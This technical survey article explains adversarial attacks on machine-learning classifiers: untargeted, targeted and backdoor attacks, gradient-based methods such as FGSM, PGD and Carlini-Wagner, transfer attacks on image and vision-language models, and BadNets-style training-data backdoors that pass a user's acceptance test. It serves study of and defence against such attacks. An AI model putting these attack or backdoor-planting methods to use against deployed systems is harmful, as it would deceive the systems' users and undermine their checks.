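# Label-indiscriminate, label-targeted and feature-targeted adversarial attacks

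## The three categories and the terms they rest on

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning classifier is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong answers. A classifier assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and an attacker can target either the training process or the trained classifier. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the subject back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping the message readable.

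Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a survey of attacks on security software, classify attacks by the error the attacker wants. In a label-indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer. For example, someone hiding from a face-recognition camera needs the system to give any name but theirs. In a label-targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as the director's name to pass a door that opens for the company's director. In a feature-targeted attack, the attacker wants errors on inputs that contain a chosen feature. For example, someone who supplies trained models to other people may want a model that works well until a particular sticker comes into view. Other work usually calls label-indiscriminate attacks "untargeted" or "error-generic", label-targeted attacks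 "targeted" or "error-specific", and feature-targeted attacks "backdoor" or "Trojan" attacks.

### Logits, probabilities and loss

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give a compact notation for what a neural-network classifier does. The input $x$ is a list of numbers; for a grey photograph, each number is the brightness of one pixel. From $x$ the network computes one raw score for each label. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

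$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$. The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The predicted label, $C(x)$, is the label with the highest probability, and $y$ is the correct label.

Suppose a traffic sign classifier has three labels, and for a photograph of a stop sign it computes logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning". Softmax turns these into 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the predicted label is "stop". These figures have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that a classifier is right 84% of the time when it gives a label 84%.

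A loss measures how far the output is from a given answer. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that answer, which is $-\ln p_y(x)$ for the correct label. The loss for the stop sign above is 0.17. If the classifier had given "stop" a probability of only 4.2%, the loss would be 3.17. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to minimize the total loss over the training examples. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss for the correct label or lower the loss for a wrong one.

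### Altering an input and poisoning the training data

An attacker can intervene before a model has finished learning or after. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "evasion" for attacks on a model already in use. The attacker alters an input, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The model's weights don't change, so other users get the same answers as before. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, typically by adding or altering training examples, which changes the weights the model learns. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a malware author who adds malicious files labeled "benign" to a malware detector's training data. This requires permission to add to or change the training set, whereas evasion requires no access to it.

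The boundary between evasion and poisoning blurs when a system keeps learning while in use. If a network monitor retrains on traffic it has accepted, a successful evasion later becomes a training example. Rosenberg and colleagues count such attacks as evasion because the poisoning is usually a by-product and works only if the evasion does.

The timing of an attack is separate from its goal. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes poisoning that raises a model's error on ordinary inputs in general, poisoning that causes mistakes on a few inputs picked in advance, and poisoning that plants a backdoor, a hidden link between a trigger and a wrong answer. With a backdoor, the attacker still has work to do after training, because somebody must put the trigger on the input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones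 in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

That description fits the usual method, in which the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and relabels them, but an attacker can control training in other ways. A dishonest supplier might set the weights directly. The FLIP attack changes only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,500 wrong labels among 50,000 training images. The trained model responded to the trigger even though the attacker had not added it to any of the images.

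### The definitions, in words and in symbols

In the survey's wording, a label-indiscriminate attack "minimizes the probability of correctly classifying a perturbed sample". A label-targeted attack maximises the probability of a specific class other than the one the model predicted before the perturbation. In a feature-targeted attack, the malicious behaviour appears only on inputs "stamped with an attack trigger". The trigger may be a single input feature or a group of feature values.

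Write $d$ for the change that the attacker makes to an input. A label-indiscriminate attack then looks for

$$\min_d \; p_y(x+d)$$

and a label-targeted attack, for a label $t \neq y$ that the attacker has chosen, looks for

$$\max_d \; p_t(x+d).$$

In both cases, the attacker may make only certain changes. For example, a person should still see a stop sign in the altered picture, or the altered malware should still run. Carlini and Wagner require the target label to differ from the correct label, while Rosenberg and colleagues require it to differ from the label the model originally predicted. The two conditions are equivalent when the original prediction was correct.

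Both formulas concern probabilities, but an attacker usually needs to change the predicted label, and lowering the correct label's probability does not always do that. The stop sign in the earlier example had probabilities of 84.4% for "stop", 11.4% for "speed limit" and 4.2% for "warning". If an attack changes these to 40%, 35% and 25%, the probability of "stop" more than halves, but "stop" is still the predicted label. If it changes them to 25%, 45% and 30%, the predicted label becomes "speed limit". That attack succeeds if the attacker wanted any mistake but fails if the attacker wanted "warning", even though the probability of "warning" has risen sevenfold.

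So any attack that reaches a chosen wrong label also causes a mistake, but the reverse holds only when there are just two labels. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" for this reason. They treat an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way of trying every wrong label in turn and keeping the one that takes the smallest change. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), most attack methods can serve either aim.

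The formal definition of a feature-targeted attack comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that Vassilev and colleagues credit with the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who pays somebody else to train a model and gets back a set of weights. The comparison is with an honestly trained model, the one that the user would have received from an honest supplier. Two functions describe the attack. The predicate $P(x)$ equals 1 if the input carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. The label rule $l(x)$ gives the label that the attacker wants for a triggered input. Ideally, for the attacker:

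- when $P(x) = 0$, the backdoored model behaves like the honestly trained one;
- when $P(x) = 1$, the backdoored model outputs $l(x)$, and $l(x)$ differs from the answer of the honestly trained model.

For inputs without the trigger, Gu and colleagues require only that the backdoored model be accurate enough, not that its answers match the honest model's. The user accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a threshold on validation data kept from the attacker. A backdoored model could therefore disagree with the honest one on many individual images and still pass.

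The condition for triggered inputs compares the backdoored model's output with that of an honestly trained model, not with the true label. Suppose the attacker wants the same label $t$ for every input, so that $l(x) = t$. A triggered image that belongs to class $t$, and that the honestly trained model would label $t$, can never meet the condition, because the attacker's target matches that model's label. The definition therefore fits a fixed target only if one leaves out such images, as experimenters have to do when they measure success.

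### Two questions under one heading

Rosenberg and colleagues group all three categories under "attack's targeting", which they explain as "the trigger conditions or the desired effect on the classifier". This phrase covers both which wrong label the attacker wants and which inputs the attack acts on. "Label-indiscriminate" and "label-targeted" describe the label, while "feature-targeted" describes the inputs and leaves open what the model should do once the trigger appears. A feature-targeted attack also needs an aim about labels, since the backdoored model has to output something.

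Other surveys use separate terms for the outputs an attack aims for and the inputs it affects. Biggio and Roli use "error specificity" for the choice between one wrong class and any wrong class, and "attack specificity" for the choice between particular samples and any sample. Cinà and colleagues keep both terms. The surveys make this distinction partly because authors disagree on whether "targeted" refers to inputs or to outputs, a disagreement that *Security Matters* (2018) also describes. An attacker can select inputs with, for example, a trigger or a list of particular samples.

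In Gu and colleagues' notation, $P$ determines the inputs and $l$ separately determines the label. They state that their definition covers both targeted attacks, where the attacker specifies the exact output, and untargeted attacks, where any incorrect label on a triggered input counts as a success. The taxonomy section of the Rosenberg survey mentions only the targeted kind, saying that attacks "can be both feature and label targeted". A later passage in the survey borrows the *BadNets* wording that a triggered model may simply lose accuracy, so the omission of untargeted attacks looks more like an oversight than a disagreement.

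Definitions of backdoor attacks often leave out untargeted ones. Cinà and colleagues define backdoor poisoning as using a label of the attacker's choosing. *CUBA* (2025), which presents an untargeted backdoor, makes the stronger claim that all existing backdoor attacks are targeted, because each ties one trigger to one target, however elaborate the trigger. The random-target attack in *BadNets*, published eight years earlier, is a counterexample. For that attack, Gu and colleagues put a sticker on images of traffic signs and gave each stickered sign a randomly selected wrong label.

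Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of attack:

| | Any wrong label will do | One chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **No trigger** | Printed eyeglass frames stop a face recogniser from identifying the wearer | Printed eyeglass frames make a face recogniser take the wearer for one particular other person |
| **Trigger** | A yellow square on any traffic sign makes a backdoored model give some wrong sign | A yellow square on a stop sign makes a backdoored model answer "speed limit" |

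Sharif and colleagues developed the eyeglass frames, and Vassilev and colleagues describe both uses. The frames are a visible object added to the scene, much like a sticker, but they belong in the row without a trigger because nobody has tampered with the face recogniser. The attackers had to work out a pattern that fools it. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, chose the yellow square freely and then trained the model to respond to it.

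An experiment in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) shows that the rows are independent. The researchers planted a backdoor with target label 0 in a CIFAR-10 classifier, then attacked the same model without the trigger, using projected gradient descent, a method that alters an image in repeated small steps. Attacks that only lowered the probability of the correct label caused mistakes at a high rate, but the mistakes spread over the other labels and label 0 was among the rarest, so the backdoor did not draw these attacks towards its own target. Attacks steered towards label 0 reached it at high rates in many configurations.

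The columns are harder to separate when a trigger is present, because a rule can specify the wanted label exactly without naming a single target. *BadBone* (2026), on backdoors in image models that other people adapt to their own tasks, describes two rules with no single target label. One sends every triggered image to the class after its own, $y + 1$ modulo the number of classes $N$, and the other picks a wrong class at random. The paper calls both "untargeted". By the test of Gu and colleagues, whether the attacker precisely specifies the output, the next-class rule would be targeted, because it determines the wanted label for every triggered image.

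### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe most of these attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. For a test set $D$ of inputs and correct labels,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}\{C(x) = y\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's stated aim is met. The aim differs from cell to cell of the table, and so does the sum. With $T(x)$ for the input $x$ after the attacker has added the trigger:

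| Attack | Inputs that should count | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, any wrong label | Those the model labels correctly before the change | $C(x+d) \neq y$ |
| No trigger, chosen label | Those that neither belong to $t$ nor get the label $t$ before the change | $C(x+d) = t$ |
| Trigger, any wrong label | All triggered inputs, beside an honestly trained model's errors on the same inputs | $C(T(x)) \neq y$ |
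| Trigger, chosen label | Triggered inputs that do not belong to $t$ | $C(T(x)) = t$ |

The restrictions on inputs keep errors the classifier would have made anyway from counting as successful attacks. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who will accept any wrong label needs to change nothing in 20% of cases. In a label-targeted attack, the success rate also depends on how the target label is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report an average case, with the target picked at random among the wrong labels, a best case, with the wrong label that was easiest to reach, and a worst case, with the hardest. The best case is close to a label-indiscriminate attack. A success rate for a label-targeted attack therefore means little unless the report states which case was used.

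An early definition of success for a trigger with one target, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), was the percentage of backdoor inputs that the model classifies as the target label. The paper counted a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85, because face-recognition systems often decline to answer below some threshold. This percentage overstates the attack's success if it includes images that already belong to the target class. On a test set with ten equally common labels, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would assign the target label to 10% of the triggered images, because that is their true label. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts only images whose true class is not the target.

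Even then, the figure includes some ordinary classification error. Dey and Islam trained a model on entirely correct labels and measured how often it classified triggered images of one class as the attacker's chosen class. The rate was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats, because classifiers confuse dogs with cats even without an attack. A 6% success rate would therefore show a small effect for trucks and deer but none for dogs and cats.

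When any wrong label will do, comparing the model's answers with the attacker's training labels is no longer a good measure of success. Gu and colleagues use that comparison for their fixed-target backdoors, where a low error means the attack worked. Their random-target attack used three kinds of sign and gave each poisoned image one of two wrong labels at random. A wrong answer on a new sign would match a fresh random draw only half the time, so even a backdoor that mislabelled every sign would score about 50%. Gu and colleagues therefore report accuracy against the correct labels, which was 1.3% on signs with the yellow square. A model trained without poisoned data got 82.0% of signs with the square right, compared with 90.0% of signs without it. The square alone lowers accuracy by 8 points, and the backdoor accounts for the further drop of about 81 points.

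Clean accuracy plays a different part in the two rows. An attack that uses no trigger and leaves the model untouched cannot change it. For a backdoor, keeping it high is half of the attacker's goal, because a user who sees poor accuracy will reject the model. Clean accuracy is also a poor warning sign of a backdoor. Dey and Islam ran FLIP with two triggers, a faint wave pattern across the whole image and a small high-contrast patch in the corner. Clean accuracy was 89.5% with the wave and 89.9% with the patch, against 92.6% for a model trained on correct labels, so the two backdoored models would have looked alike to a user who checked only ordinary images. The attack's success rate was 99.7% with the wave and 32.4% with the patch. The patch result comes from a single run and is far below the 99.9% originally published for FLIP.

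Testing on ordinary images also doesn't show how exact the trigger is. An input may contain something close to the trigger, but $P(x)$ is still 0 by definition, so the backdoor should not activate. The 2017 paper on targeted backdoors measures this with the success rate "with a wrong key". The experimenter adds a different trigger from the one in the poisoned data, excludes inputs whose true label is the target, and measures what fraction of the rest the model assigns to the target label. This rate should be 0% if the backdoor works as its maker intended.

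## Changing an image's label without altering the model

An attacker who cannot interfere with a classifier's training can still change the images it receives. Suppose a classifier has three labels, A, B and C. For a photograph of class A, it computes logits of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so it correctly predicts A. One attacker wants the classifier to predict any label except A, while another wants it to predict C. Both may change each pixel only slightly, so that a person still sees the same photograph. Assume for now that both have a copy of the classifier, including its weights.

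### The fast gradient sign method

Both attackers start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one number for each pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

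Here $L(x,y)$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows in any pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component. The step therefore brightens or darkens each pixel by $\epsilon$, whichever would raise the loss, even if the pixel has little effect on it.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can alter the label by considering a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If the weights have average size $m$ and every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps the attacker, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still moves by only $\epsilon$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With $m = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1,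 the score moves by 1.5, which is more than the gap between A and B in the example. Random noise of the same strength is a poor attack because the effects of the pixel changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.004.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the step to work, even though their outputs are not simply weighted sums of their inputs. In their best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel made the GoogLeNet network label a panda as a gibbon. In tests on handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error rate was 99.9% for a simple classifier and 89.4% for a neural network.

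### Projected gradient descent

One large step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big),$$

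where $\alpha$ is the size of one step. The projection $\Pi$ enforces the limit: if a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, $\Pi$ puts it back at the edge of the permitted range. The attacker can start from a random point within that range and run the procedure several times, in case one run ends in a poor place.

Repeating the step makes the attack much more effective when the attacker has the model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested single-step and repeated attacks on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. The single step caused errors on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps caused errors on 99.6%.

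The procedure could still miss worse images within the limit. Mądry and colleagues looked for them by running it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, far apart from one another, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

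They also used the procedure to train more resistant classifiers. Their training objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d}\; L(x+d,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $d$ for any permitted change to the image. The inner part searches for the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. This is adversarial training, and the attack inside it is label-indiscriminate, since it raises the loss on the correct label and ignores which wrong label benefits. If training fully succeeded, so that no permitted change could move an image away from its correct label, no attacker could reach a chosen label either. In 2017 it was far from succeeding on CIFAR-10, where the trained network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack in the tests.

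### The sign change that aims at a chosen label

To aim at a chosen label $t$, the attacker makes two changes to the formula. The loss now refers to $t$ instead of the correct label, and the step goes down the gradient instead of up. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two versions side by side, and the second is

$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big).$$

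The attack needs both the new label $t$ and the minus sign. Keeping the plus sign would push the image away from $t$, while keeping the old label would make the classifier more confident in the correct answer. The same two changes turn projected gradient descent into a label-targeted attack. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with extending the single step to chosen labels and to repeated steps in 2016.

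### The two aims on three labels

The difference between the aims is easiest to see if one pretends that the attacker can move the logits directly. For the correct label A, the cross-entropy loss is $-z_A + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its rate of change with each logit is that label's probability, minus 1 in the case of A itself:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}\{i = A\}.$$

Raising the loss on A therefore moves the logits for A, B and C in the direction (−0.335, +0.245, +0.090). A's logit falls, and the other two rise in proportion to their current probabilities. If the attacker keeps this direction fixed and adds $s$ times this vector to the logits, A's logit becomes $2 - 0.335s$ and B's becomes $1 + 0.245s$. The two are equal when $s$ is about 1.73. The vector has Euclidean length 0.424, so the logits have moved a distance of about 0.73. Just beyond that point, the model predicts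 B.

The attacker who wants C lowers the loss on C. That moves the logits in the direction (−0.665, −0.245, +0.910). C starts 2 below A and gains 1.575 on it for each unit of $s$, so they meet when $s$ is about 1.27. This direction is longer, with length 1.153, and the distance comes to about 1.46. A third attacker, who wants B in particular, gives a useful comparison:

| Aim | Direction for A, B, C | Logits when A loses its lead | Distance |
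|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | −0.335, +0.245, +0.090 | 1.42, 1.42, 0.16 | 0.73 |
| B | −0.665, +0.755, −0.090 | 1.53, 1.53, −0.06 | 0.71 |
| C | −0.665, −0.245, +0.910 | 1.16, 0.69, 1.16 | 1.46 |

Reaching C takes twice the distance of reaching B because C's score starts twice as far below A's. An attacker who accepts any wrong label gets B, and would never reach C by continuing in the same direction, since B's score starts higher than C's and rises faster.

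The distance in the row for B is slightly shorter than in the row for any wrong label, even though an attacker who accepts B or C should never need a greater distance than one who insists on B. The extra distance comes from the method, because raising the loss on A also raises C's score, which doesn't help. This is a small example of the inaccuracy that Carlini and Wagner attribute to untargeted attacks.

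The simplification ignores that an attacker changes pixels, and that one pixel usually affects all three logits at once. There may be no permitted change that raises C while lowering A and B in the proportions above. Goodfellow and colleagues make the related point that, in a classifier with several labels, a single change to the image usually can't line up with the weights of every label. Some logits may also respond to the pixels much more strongly than others, so C could be easier to reach than B despite its lower starting score. The attack's limit applies to the largest change in a pixel, not to how far the logits move. The direction also changes during the attack, because raising the loss on A increasingly favours B as B's probability grows.

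The same order holds on a real network. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change that would fool Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They again measured distance as the square root of the summed squares, this time using the differences in pixel values between the original and altered images. The average distance was 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a randomly chosen label and 2.22 for the label the network considered least likely. When they counted altered pixels instead, the averages were 48, 410 and 5,200. With full access to an undefended network, producing a chosen label required larger changes than producing any wrong label, but all of these attacks succeeded on every image.

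The fast gradient sign method was much less suited to producing a chosen label. In the same experiment it always produced a wrong label, but it reached a random target for only 2% of images and the least likely label for none. Repeated small steps raised those two figures to 99% and 98%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, offer a geometric explanation. They changed a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, the gradient of one network and a random direction at right angles to it. However far they went, each of the five networks gave at most 21 different labels out of 1,000. A single straight step can reach only a few labels, so a label chosen in advance is unlikely to be among them.

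### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

Cross-entropy is an indirect measure of what the second attacker wants, which is for C's logit to exceed all the others. Carlini and Wagner built that condition into the loss. For a target label $t$ it is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner maximum is the highest score among the labels other than the target. With $\kappa$ set to 0, the loss is the amount by which that score exceeds the target's, and it falls to 0 when the two are equal. With a larger $\kappa$, the search continues until the target's score is higher by $\kappa$, so the classifier mislabels the altered image with more confidence. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can instead use as the loss the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

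In the three-label example the target is C, and the loss starts at 2, the gap between A and C. The most direct way to reduce it is to lower A and raise C equally, leaving B unchanged. All three labels tie at logits of 1, 1 and 1, after a distance of 1.41, compared with 1.46 for cross-entropy. C then has to exceed both A and B, so the inner maximum switches to whichever of the two is larger. When any wrong label is acceptable, the mirror-image loss lowers A and raises B, and the distance to a tie is 0.71, compared with 0.73 for cross-entropy.

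Carlini and Wagner combine this loss with the size of the change:

$$\min_d \; \|d\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+d).$$

The constant $c$ sets how much reaching the target label matters relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too low, the image keeps its original label. If it is too high, the search reaches the target label with a larger change than necessary. Repeated trials are used to look for the smallest $c$ that still gives the target label.

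Rosenberg and colleagues describe the margin as a difference between probabilities, but the original definition uses logits. Carlini and Wagner tested both on handwritten digits with random target labels, using three ways of keeping pixel values valid. The logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases. When a classifier is very sure of its answer, the target's probability is close to zero and small changes to the image barely affect it, so the gradient provides little guidance for the search. The target's logit still changes at a fairly steady rate.

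Defensive distillation shows how much a weak attack can distort a robustness figure. This defence trains a network on the probabilities produced by another network, in a way that makes the final logits about 100 times larger. Softmax then gives almost exactly 1 for one label and 0 for the rest, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss often rounds to zero. Earlier tests found that the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but those attacks had failed to find altered images that existed. Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached the chosen label on every image they tried, even with the hardest target, and the changes were not much larger than on an undefended network.

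### Counting one image under both aims

An image that gets a chosen wrong label has also lost its correct one, so the success rate on a given set of altered images is at least as high when any wrong label counts as when only the chosen label does. Liu and colleagues measured both rates in an attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They altered 100 photographs, each with a target label in mind. Clarifai gave 76 of them labels unrelated to their true content, but only 18 got labels close to the target. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so Liu and colleagues had to judge by eye which ones counted as close.

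The inequality applies to a single set of altered images, but published success rates usually come from two different sets. An attacker who wants any mistake and one who wants C alter the same photograph differently. In the logit example, suppose each can move the image a distance of 1. The first attacker's image is labelled B. The second attacker reaches the limit before C's logit exceeds A's, so the image is still labelled A and the attempt fails under both aims. Counting the second attacker's images as attempts at any mistake would therefore underestimate how easily an attacker can cause one.

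Label-indiscriminate and label-targeted success rates have different baselines. An attack that replaced the correct label with a random wrong one would have a label-indiscriminate success rate of 100%, but it would produce a chosen wrong label only about 0.1% of the time with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A label-targeted rate of 20% can therefore reflect much more control over the classifier than a label-indiscriminate rate of 60%, so it makes little sense to rank attacks with different aims by their success rates.

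### Transfer between models

An attacker without a copy of the classifier can alter an image using a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. An altered image that fools both is said to transfer. Liu and colleagues tested transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. When they aimed for any wrong label, 61% to 95% of the images made on one network also fooled another, depending on the pair. When they aimed for a chosen label, the network used to make the images assigned every image its chosen label, but a different network did so for only 0% to 4% of them.

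They then made the images using the averaged probabilities of four networks and tested them on the fifth. When any wrong label counted as a success, 94% to 100% of the images now transferred. When the label had to be a chosen one, the rate rose to between 11% and 46%. The images made for a chosen label also carried larger changes, with a typical pixel difference of about 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with about 17 for the others, so the gap in transfer rates would probably be wider if the changes were equally large.

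The experiment with the anemone fish suggests why. Around the original photograph, all five networks had much the same boundary for the region where they gave the correct label, so a change that makes one network mislabel the image often makes another mislabel it too. Further out, the networks could give the same altered image different wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues had deliberately chosen target labels far in meaning from the true ones, which made their task harder. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, measured how much the choice matters by ranking the 1,000 labels by the probability they had for each image. Their best method transferred 38.0% of the time when the target was the second-ranked label, 11.2% for the hundredth and 1.7% for the last. ("Feature" in their title refers to the network's internal activity, and their attack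 has no trigger.)

By 2026 the gap was much smaller for some methods. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 photographs, usually with ResNet-50 as the substitute. They first confirmed an awkward property of repeated steps. On VGG-16, another network, the single-step attack succeeded on 54.6% of images and the ten-step version on only 36.5%, although the ten-step version was far better on ResNet-50 itself. The extra steps had fitted the image to peculiarities of the substitute. Newer attacks counter this by calculating the gradient on transformed copies of the image, so that the change has to work under many variations. Wang and colleagues ran five attacks of this kind for both aims, and the table gives their average success on the seven undefended networks other than ResNet-50:

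| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| STM (mixes in copies in other visual styles) | 79.3% | 15.1% |
| OPS (applies random transformations and noise) | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| DeCoWA (bends and stretches the image) | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| L2T (learns which transformations to combine) | 85.5% | 77.6% |

With the first four attacks, it is still easy to remove the correct label and hard to reach the chosen one. L2T nearly closes the gap between the two. Its label-targeted rate ranged from 41.5% on the network ViT to 93.6% on Visformer. The 2016 finding that chosen labels rarely transfer therefore no longer holds for undefended image classifiers in general, but it still holds for the method that Liu and colleagues proposed. When Wang and colleagues retested that method on four transformer networks, a newer design than any in the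 original study, it caused errors on 32% to 68% of images but reached the chosen label on fewer than 1%.

On Visformer, L2T's success rate was 93.6% for a chosen label and 88.0% for any wrong label. The first rate can never exceed the second on the same images, but these rates came from different images. Following common practice, Wang and colleagues gave label-targeted attacks 300 steps and label-indiscriminate attacks 10. The table therefore compares a long search for the harder aim with a short search for the easier one. With equal steps, label-indiscriminate success rates would probably exceed label-targeted ones by more than the table shows.

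### Transfer to defended models

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacks against five defences. One is adversarial training. Randomised smoothing lets the classifier vote over many noisy copies of an image. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to clean the image before classification. The table shows the highest success rate that any attack achieved against each defence, leaving out the label-targeted results for OPS:

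| Defence | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 70.8% | 0.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 85.7% | 0.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.9% | 2.9% |
| NRP | 96.0% | 18.1% |
| HGD | 98.1% | 86.8% |

Against defenses other than HGD, an attacker who made images on an undefended substitute model could often cause a mistake but could seldom choose which one. These figures don't cover an attacker who has the defended model itself and can follow its gradients.

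The first column overstates the effect of the attacks, at least for adversarial training. Against that defence, even the weakest attack scored 38.4%, and many stronger ones scored only a few points more. The most likely reason is that the defended network mislabels roughly that share of the photographs even without an attack, and that Wang and colleagues counted those mistakes as successes. Such mistakes hardly affect the second column, because they seldom match the target.

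OPS is an exception. Its reported label-targeted success rates were 45.2% against adversarial training, 36.3% against randomised smoothing, 48.8% against NRP and 39.1% against DiffPure. All four are higher than its average on undefended networks, and no other attack exceeded 0.4% against adversarial training or randomised smoothing. Wang and colleagues' printed formula for the success rate counts any wrong label. They cannot have used it for most of their label-targeted results, because a network with so many ordinary errors would never score near zero, but they may have used it by mistake for OPS on defended models. They do not discuss these OPS results, and they conclude that all the label-targeted attacks of this kind have limited effect on defended models.

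### Vision-language models

Transfer attacks now extend to models that connect pictures with text. These models often have no fixed list of labels, so targeted and untargeted attacks need broader definitions. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) defines a targeted attack as one that forces a specified output, and an untargeted attack as one that makes the model perform worse without specifying the wrong output. Its experiments use untargeted attacks in which the attacker never interacts with the model under attack, and can only alter the picture slightly and replace one token (a word or part of a word) in the text.

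*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports how well a new attack, RAO, transfers in retrieval, where a model finds the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. The average success rate on unseen models was between 47% and 71%, depending on the substitute model, but rates varied widely between pairs of models. Examples made on one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, succeeded about 84% of the time on another version of CLIP. On ALBEF, which has a different design, they succeeded 32% of the time when the task was to find the caption and 50% when it was to find the picture. CLIP and ALBEF both date from 2021 and are much smaller than the assistants in general use in 2026, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

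Researchers are also working on the harder aim of making vision-language models produce a chosen output, for example with the transfer attack *SGHA-Attack* (2026). The retrieval rates are no guide to how often such an attack would succeed. On image classifiers, OPS transferred almost perfectly when any wrong label counted as success, but it produced the chosen label less than a quarter of the time, while L2T did well at both. To compare the two aims on vision-language models, researchers would have to run the same attacks for both, with the same number of steps.

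## BadNets: a trigger that produces one chosen label

An attacker who controls a classifier's training can choose in advance what will fool it. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and named their backdoored networks BadNets. Their single-target experiments, in which a trigger produces one wrong label, are the standard example of an attack that is both feature-targeted and label-targeted.

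### Why the user's test passes

As in the first section, a user hires a trainer and accepts the finished network if it is accurate enough on images the trainer has never seen. The user also chooses the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers), so the trainer controls only the weights.

Keeping the test images secret stops the trainer from tuning the network to them, but it does not protect against a backdoor. The images contain no trigger, so the test measures only how the network behaves when $P(x) = 0$. A larger test set without triggers would only measure that behavior more precisely.

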